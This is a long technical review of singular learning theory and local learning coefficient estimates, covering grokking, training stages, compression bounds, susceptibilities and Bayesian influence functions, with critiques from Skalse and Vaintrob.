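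A network can do this task well in two ways. It can memorize the M rules and weight each by how well it fits the examples, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training rules. Or it can use ridge regression, a form of least squares that works for any rule, including new ones.

When M was 128 or less, the trained networks behaved like the memorizing strategy, and when M was 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression during training, then rose again as the network specialized.

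The proposed explanation is the trade-off between loss and LLC in the free energy formula. If ridge regression has the higher loss and the lower LLC, a Bayesian learner prefers it at small n but not at large n. This argument requires only the order of the two coefficients, because their exact difference would affect only when the switch happens.

To test the order, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of each network at the end of training. The estimate for the memorizing networks rose with the number of rules, M, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour through ridge regression first appeared. The comparison controls for training step, architecture and starting weights. The detour was measured independently of the LLC, but the two were matched across networks rather than over time.

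Three difficulties weaken it. First, the estimates use different losses, because the ridge value comes from the network with unlimited rules and each memorizing network has its own M rules. Second, the sampler had not settled at the final checkpoints of the networks with few rules, which usually makes the estimate too low and would exaggerate the rise with M. Third, the estimate stopped rising above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the networks may only partly implement the memorizing strategy.

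During training, the estimate spiked around the step where the error on new rules was lowest for some of the smaller intermediate values of M, as the explanation predicts. That step was 2,570 for M = 16 and 14,700 for M = 128. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weak or missing. For these values, the step with the lowest error fell near or within a period when the estimate declined in all the networks, which may have hidden the spike.

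The theory also predicts that every network will eventually leave ridge regression, because memorizing always gives a lower loss in principle. But networks with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had limited capacity, too little training or a loss of flexibility late in training, or that gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian pattern. They also assume that the lower-order terms of the free energy cancel between the two solutions, but in other networks those terms can be larger than the ones kept in the formula.

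They swept nβ and the step size for 25 combinations of network and checkpoint, looking for a range in which the estimate hardly depended on the step size. Then they chose the largest nβ that met this criterion and applied one setting everywhere. They describe the choice as a compromise that allows a fair comparison. They draw no conclusion from the sweep about whether the order of networks changes with nβ.

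### Grokking

Grokking is a cleaner test in one respect, since the training loss is nearly the same before and after the network generalizes. A change in the estimated coefficient therefore can't be explained just by a better fit to the training data.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats grokking as a move from a basin with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. The networks add numbers modulo a prime p and have one hidden layer with a squaring activation. For a typical perfect solution with K hidden units, the paper derives a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2, as long as K is not too large. With p = 53, each unit adds 79 to the coefficient, compared with 79.5 in a regular model, so the typical solution is almost regular. If a solution uses only some of its units, K in the formula becomes the number of distinct units in use, and the coefficient falls in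 proportion.

The derivation gives an order of coefficients that doesn't depend on the sampler, which the transformer studies lack. It holds for idealized solutions under regularity conditions, so Vaintrob's objection about approximate solutions still applies. In the experiments, the estimated curves tracked the onset of generalization and correlated with the severity of grokking across training settings. This is evidence that the estimates change when generalization begins, but not that they predict it. Unlike the transformer studies, this study also estimated coefficients at several temperatures in order to extrapolate.

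The paper also doesn't treat training time as a growing sample size, because a grokking network is trained on the same data throughout. It uses the LLC only to identify which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer, and attributes the timing of the change to training dynamics.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict when grokking happens. He trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53 on 40% of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. For those, he estimated the LLC once before and once after grokking and computed the difference in free energy. He proposed, by analogy with chemical reaction rates, that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on that difference.

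The points sloped consistently downward but the fit was poor. Lakkapragada counts this as support, although his formula predicts an upward slope if the constant that acts as an inverse temperature is positive. Each run has only two estimates, so the experiment can't show whether the estimate changed before the network generalized. He repeated the test on 60 tiny networks that go through several sudden changes. The slope was upward or downward depending on how he detected the changes, and he called the result inconclusive. His table of sampler settings gives the step size, γ and the number of steps but not nβ, so readers can't tell from it how finely the estimates resolve the loss.

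### Training step, falling loss and weight size

An estimate that rises steadily correlates with everything else that rises during training, which was the weakness of the Pythia results. Curves that turn downwards are more informative, because a steady trend in training time can't produce both rises and falls. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimate fell during the third stage in their language model, and during the third and fourth stages in their regression network.

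Falling loss can raise the estimate in the two ways described earlier, even if the LLC doesn't change. At the language-model settings, if noise ruined the predictions at every checkpoint, λ̂ would rise by 22 for every nat the loss fell. For a checkpoint 0.5 nats up a steep slope, λ̂ would be about 11 too low. This second bias is largest early in training, so it doesn't meet the condition that the bias stay constant across checkpoints.

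Neither effect explains the later stages of the regression network's training, when the estimate fell while performance on typical inputs kept improving. The sampled loss must have fallen faster than the loss at the checkpoint. Comparisons between heads also avoid the problem, because all the heads in one network share the same starting loss.

Weight size is harder to rule out, because the pull makes the estimate depend on the scale of the weights. If a normalization layer rescales the previous layer's output to a fixed size, doubling that previous layer's weights doesn't change what the network computes. But a direction in those weights that contributed 0.25 to the estimate now contributes 0.1, so growing weights make the network look simpler.

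In other parts of a network, the effect has the opposite sign. In the squaring networks of the grokking study, the curvature at a solution grows with the fourth power of the weights' scale. If two solutions fit equally well but one has weights 10% smaller, its curvature would be about a third lower, other things being equal. That study's training objective penalizes large weights, and earlier work has tied grokking to changes in weight size. A fall in λ̂ when the network generalizes could therefore partly reflect smaller weights.

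Hoogland and colleagues plot the size of the weights next to the LLC curves of both networks, so readers can compare the turning points, but they don't correct the estimates for weight size. They conjecture that the collapse of normalization weights in the regression network, itself a change in weight size, accounts for part of the fall in the estimate because it makes the outputs insensitive to many other parameters. In that case the fall would reflect a real simplification of the network. Repeating the measurement with a pull and noise scaled to the size of each weight would help to distinguish such a simplification from an effect of weight size on the estimate.

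### Models of different sizes

The argument for comparing LLC estimates across checkpoints doesn't extend to models of different sizes. Carroll and colleagues call the LLC architecture-dependent. When they repeated their experiment with three smaller transformers, they compared each network with a baseline of the same architecture.

The estimator makes the problem worse. Suppose a larger network replaces a single weight w with the sum of a hundred weights. Both networks can compute the same functions, and the LLC is ½ in each. But moving all hundred weights together changes the output more than moving w by the same distance, and the curvature along that direction is a hundred times larger. If nβh is 0.01·γ in the small network, the estimate is 0.005 there and 0.25 in the larger one, a fifty-fold difference even when both compute the same function.

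Two other experiments by Lakkapragada show when comparisons across sizes work and when they fail. He used the same γ, step size and number of steps in both.

In one of them, he trained linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs and a middle layer of width r. The expected coefficient is r(200 − r)/2. His fitted curve, leaving out its constant term, is 11% to 13% below that at every width. The bias is nearly proportional to the coefficient, so the curve still ranks the networks correctly.

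In the other, he fitted 500 points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so its LLC is (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lowest when the inputs lay in the narrowest range, between −½ and ½.

Two polynomials that agree on an interval are the same polynomial, so restricting the inputs to an interval does not make the model singular, contrary to Lakkapragada's conclusion. Directions in parameter space that barely affect the output better explain the low estimates. For inputs between −½ and ½, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth, which is too little for the sampler to detect. With 500 points, a polynomial of degree 1,000 also has at least 501 directions in which the training loss doesn't change at all.

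In a footnote, he also compares LLC estimates for two models on a task with a sinusoidal target. He expected one, a wide ReLU network, to memorize and the other, a small linear model built from the right waves, to generalize. The ReLU network had the lower estimate.

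## What alignment work needs the measurement to be

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, want to use the LLC for several purposes. Some require Watanabe's theorems to be accurate for the trained network, while others need only a working sampler.

| Use | What it requires | Does it depend on the fixed-dimension limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why networks generalize | the theorems themselves, applied to networks as people train them | yes |
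| Bounding how far a model or a capability can be compressed | an absolute value of λ, and the constant in the volume law | yes |
| Marking stages of training | estimates that put checkpoints in the right order | no |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | samples from the local posterior | no |

### Explaining why networks generalize

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain generalization. He compares a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which should predict badly, with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 MNIST images, which predicts well. He thinks generalization is puzzling only when data are scarce relative to what the model can express. Any well-behaved learner is already known from classical statistics to generalize with unlimited data, so he argues that a theorem about that limit does not explain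 the puzzling case.

His second objection would apply at any n. A Bayesian learner's inferences from a few examples depend on its prior and on which parameter settings produce which functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they can't imply that settings with a low coefficient compute simple functions.

Skalse illustrates this with a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials, in which the coefficient of x^k is a product of k + 1 parameters. The only data point is (1, 1). He claims that the theory favours x⁴ over simpler functions through the same point, because more parameter changes leave x⁴ unchanged.

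The example doesn't work as he describes it. If the true function is a single power of x, each of the five polynomial coefficients adds ½ to λ, whether its target is 0 or 1. So λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the small log log n term favours the constant. Daniel Murfet, a coauthor of several of the LLC papers, replied at the time that he wasn't sure which function had the lower coefficient.

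Murfet nevertheless accepted that a model can have a lower coefficient at a function most people would call more complex. One example is the model of Lau and colleagues that mixes a simple function with a lookup table. Skalse called his own polynomial pathological and said that low coefficients almost certainly go with simple functions in neural networks. But he considers this an extra assumption, and thinks that anyone who makes it no longer needs the theory. His explanation is that far more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient descent roughly samples from the settings that fit the data.

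Murfet divided the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it, apart from some open issues, such as whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people give them. He wrote that the theory is far from answering that, since its only specific results on neural networks concerned tanh, shallow ReLU and deep linear networks.

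He did claim a useful reduction. If one setting drawn at random from the posterior makes the predictions, its expected loss is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the best achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the predictions vary across the posterior. (For a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2.) The second question then becomes why networks have low L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant, but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions gets closer to a solution. The reduction also relies on the fixed-dimension limit, because the formula is the leading term of an expansion in n.

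Murfet concluded that the theory's value at that time lay in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure", which might eventually lead back to generalization. Skalse agreed that the theory could help there. Murfet also conceded that some popular explanations had led readers to believe the theory had solved the second question.

### What remains open about gradient descent

Even a complete account of Bayesian generalization would not fully explain how neural networks generalize, because engineers train them with gradient descent. Skalse doesn't consider this a serious problem, since he regards gradient descent as empirically similar to Bayesian sampling. In his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine treats the question as unresolved and offers the problem "Opposing staircases" as a first step.

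The setting, which Furman and Lau also used, is a deep linear network that learns its target one singular value at a time. In a two-layer network with suitable starting weights, the learned strength a of a singular value s follows τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ sets the speed of training, so the network learns larger values first. During each plateau in the loss, the weights are near a saddle point, where moving in some directions would still reduce the loss.

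The LLC is undefined at a saddle, because the region with lower loss doesn't shrink as the tolerance goes to zero. Levine asks for a substitute, and for a proof or refutation that the substitute rises at each step as the loss falls. One candidate he gives is the exponent for the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

This candidate fails even in a network with two weights, because it falls as the network learns. Let the weights a and b have the loss ½(s − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its saddle value by about s·|ab|, so the region where the difference is less than ε has an area proportional to ε·log(1/ε), and the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is ½. Relabelling the data with the network's own outputs, as Furman and Lau did, makes the weights at every plateau a perfect solution, but in wide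 networks the exact coefficient is then the same at every step.

Levine raises a further problem that matters more for safety. Even if training did favour solutions with low coefficients, nothing in the theory shows that such a solution behaves as intended. It could use a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training data but fails elsewhere. He also asks whether a low coefficient forces a network to use a mechanism that people can read from its weights. His test case is a squaring network that adds modulo an odd number p. Such a network can solve the task with waves, one frequency per neuron, and he asks whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest local coefficient has this form. The first nontrivial case is p = 5 with nine hidden neurons.

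### Compression limits and the theft of weights

Someone who steals a model has to move its weights out of the developer's computers. A developer who knew the smallest number of bytes that could carry a dangerous capability could set limits on outgoing traffic accordingly. Urdshals and colleagues mention this application and suggest that later work might produce robust bounds on the information needed to transmit a capability. They also point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to compress models, so private methods are probably ahead of published ones. That makes a theoretical limit more useful than a record of the best compression so far.

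This use needs an absolute value, and current estimates are unsuitable for it. The study's formula gives the total number of bits for a network as λ·log₂(1/ε). With λ = 300 and the study's tolerance of ε = 0.5, Pythia-6.9B would fit into 38 bytes, whereas storing its weights at four bits each takes about 3.5 gigabytes. The study's main result, a correlation between estimates and compressibility across checkpoints, doesn't help choose a value between these two sizes.

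The description-length theorem also gives the wrong kind of bound for security. It proves that a code of a certain length exists, which is an upper bound on how much a sender needs to transmit. A defender needs a lower bound, showing that no code can be much shorter, even one that relies on retraining the network after the theft.

A bound based on a language model's whole training objective may also be far above what one capability requires, because much of the model's capacity goes to memorized text. Measuring the loss on data for that capability would be more relevant. But Urdshals and colleagues say their framework isn't strong enough for most capabilities, which involve the probability of a long answer to a prompt. They leave bounds for specific capabilities to future work.

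### Marking stages of training

A researcher who wants to notice that a network is changing needs only estimates whose bias doesn't reverse the order of checkpoints. The studies of training stages in small transformers are the main evidence that this is feasible. Alignment researchers also want to know which component is changing and what it has started to do.

Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B. They used interventions, such as replacing a component's output with zero, to identify a five-stage circuit for matching brackets. Then they compared each component's effect on the predictions with the curvature of the loss around its weights at all 154 checkpoints. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the sum of the curvatures tracked changes in causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

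They also examined the estimate at high nβ, where it comes closest to counting constrained directions. There it tracked causal changes across the components as a group, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. So at a billion parameters, local geometry may be enough to detect a change but not to identify the mechanism responsible.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network responds to a small shift in its training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for small language models. The property can be any function φ(w) of the weights, such as the loss on a test set or a quantity tied to one attention head.

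Suppose the data distribution moves from q towards another distribution q′, so that a fraction h of the data comes from q′. The loss becomes L + h·ΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Each setting w in the local posterior then has its weight multiplied by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)). Settings that do badly on the new data lose weight, and the average of φ shifts. Differentiating at h = 0 gives

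χ(φ) = (1/nβ)·d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov[φ, ΔL],

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the local posterior. No one has to change the data or retrain anything to compute the right-hand side. The sampler records φ and ΔL at each draw, and the covariance between them is the answer. The identity is exact for any nβ and any number of parameters, so the ratio n/d plays no part in it.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the largest test so far in which researchers acted on susceptibilities and retrained the network. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during its training. The training data were pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. Such reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this bias with three sets of pairs. In the Easy set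 the correct answer has the fancier style, in the Normal set the styles match, and in the Hard set the wrong answer has the fancier style.

They sampled the local posterior around the trained weights and computed how each training pair affected the average loss on each of the three sets. Then they set a target of doing worse on Easy and better on Hard, and solved for the weight on each training pair that should produce this change. *Patterning* (2026) had introduced this inversion, but until then researchers had tried it only on small transformers with synthetic tasks. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds.

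| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The retrained model relied less on style, as intended, but it wasn't more accurate overall. The calculation used losses on RM-Bench, so the gain on Hard tests only whether the method can control a chosen quantity. Scores fell slightly on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Two other results suggest that the weights on the training pairs were meaningful. When accuracy collapsed on one group of safety questions, Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by ablation. The same weights also reduced the style bias in Gemma 2 2B and 27B, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B.

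This experiment uses no value of λ, so errors in estimating λ don't affect its outcome. The outcome does depend on whether the local posterior predicts the effect of retraining, which the identity doesn't guarantee. Suppose a shift in the data moves the best value of one weight slightly, in a direction with curvature c. Retraining to convergence would move the weight the full distance, but the mean of the local posterior moves only a fraction nβc/(nβc + γ) of it. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the fraction is one half for c = 10 and 1% for c = 0.1. Susceptibilities therefore understate how far retraining moves the weights in flatter directions, by the same factor that reduces the contribution of those directions to λ̂.

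Levine reports that researchers have also used estimators from the same theory to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with more than a billion parameters.

### Bayesian influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example affects a network's behaviour. The classical version requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which doesn't exist for a singular model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with a covariance over the local posterior:

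BIF(z, φ) = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)],

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on the training example z. If the loss on z and the property φ rise and fall together as the weights vary, then giving z more weight in training should lower φ. To estimate this, one runs several SGLD chains, records both quantities at every draw and computes the ordinary sample covariance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) adopts the same formula and notes that it requires only posterior samples.

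For draws close to the trained weights, the formula reduces to a familiar one. Let g and g_φ be the gradients of ℓ(z; w) and φ, and H the matrix of second derivatives. In a quadratic valley,

BIF ≈ −gᵀ·(nβH + γI)⁻¹·g_φ.

Apart from a factor of nβ, this is the classical influence function with γI added so that the inverse exists. If the pull outweighs the loss in every direction, H drops out and the result is −g·g_φ/γ. In that case the method only measures whether two gradients point the same way and doesn't need a sampler.

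The Gemma experiment also tests this method at 9 billion parameters, because a single training pair's susceptibility is its Bayesian influence minus the average influence of all the pairs. The covariance formulas are otherwise the same, and subtracting the average only sets the zero point.

The main risk for both methods is the sampler. In the Pythia-1B tests by Ji and colleagues, the draws changed the model's predictions unless the pull dominated the loss. A covariance over such draws is still valid, but it describes networks that no longer behave like the trained one. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the covariance would be close to a comparison of gradients, by the formula above. Ji and colleagues didn't test susceptibilities or influence functions, and the Gemma result suggests that useful settings exist for at least one model. Repeating the Gemma experiment with gradient comparisons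 in place of sampled covariances would show how much the sampling adds.

### Vaintrob's thermodynamic reading

Both methods work without reference to singularities, which is Vaintrob's main argument in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He proposes keeping the measurements, naming them with physics terms such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, and no longer assuming that an expansion around a singularity explains them. He compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, which gives physicists deep intuition although many systems don't obey it. He considers the results on susceptibilities, influence functions and attention heads very good, and thinks researchers can interpret them without the singular limit.

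Loss corresponds exactly to energy and 1/nβ to temperature, so λ̂ is how far the average energy is above the trained network's, divided by the temperature. Vaintrob calls λ̂ the heat capacity, but strictly, heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature, which the variance estimator measures. In the valley with a million directions, the heat capacity is much lower than λ̂.

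λ̂ also has a precise meaning at every temperature. If F is the free energy of the local posterior, with the loss measured from its value at w*, then

λ̂ = dF/d log(nβ)

for any fixed γ. Adding up λ̂ over a range of log(nβ) therefore gives the change in free energy, whether or not there is a singularity. Watanabe's theorem adds the claim that λ̂ eventually levels off at λ, which would allow a single measurement to stand for all larger values of nβ.

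Without that claim, extrapolating from λ̂ at one temperature can give a badly wrong free energy. In the million-direction valley, λ̂ is 57 at nβ = 10. If it stayed at 57 up to nβ = 10⁹, the free energy would rise by about 1,050 nats. The actual rise is about 3.95 million nats. On the thermodynamic reading, 57 is a correct measurement at one temperature, and computing the free energy requires measurements at many more.

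Vaintrob may have been more optimistic before. A commenter on Skalse's post wrote that realistic networks have large enough samples to show approximate singularities. The commenter is apparently Vaintrob, since he mentions joint work with Vaintrob's coauthor Nina Rimsky (now Panickssery). In the later post, Vaintrob expects any singular model to fail to predict the behaviour of interest in most of these experiments, but he still hopes that singularities will matter in some smaller set of variables other than the weights.

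### How far researchers at Timaeus agree

Vaintrob writes that the field is already moving in his direction, and papers with authors from Timaeus partly support this. Urdshals and colleagues, four of whom list Timaeus as their affiliation, write that the main obstacle to using the LLC to evaluate compression is that they lack access to the true coefficient. But they also write that the LLC estimate has a sound theoretical foundation, and that degeneracy, rather than curvature, makes the leading contribution to compressibility. Vaintrob's proposal would drop the second of these claims for networks of this size.

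The work on susceptibilities uses much of the vocabulary he recommends. *Structural Inference* defines a susceptibility as a response function, a term from physics. It interprets a component's susceptibility as a "rate of change" of its LLC, and presents this as a link to Bayesian generalization error. That interpretation, unlike the measurement, requires λ̂ to be close to the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) likewise relates susceptibilities to the data-refined LLC. Its definition of a susceptibility also requires only a posterior localized at the trained weights.

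Murfet has since moved to Resolution, another research organization, where he and his coauthors wrote the Gemma paper. They derive their formulas from linear response theory, the physics of small disturbances, and treat the posterior as a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for systems at a fixed temperature. They still describe the programme as grounded in singular learning theory. Their reason for sampling the posterior is that the way a network computes its answers shows up in how the loss changes around its weights. This claim is weaker than the one Vaintrob rejects, since it would hold even for a valley with no singularity.
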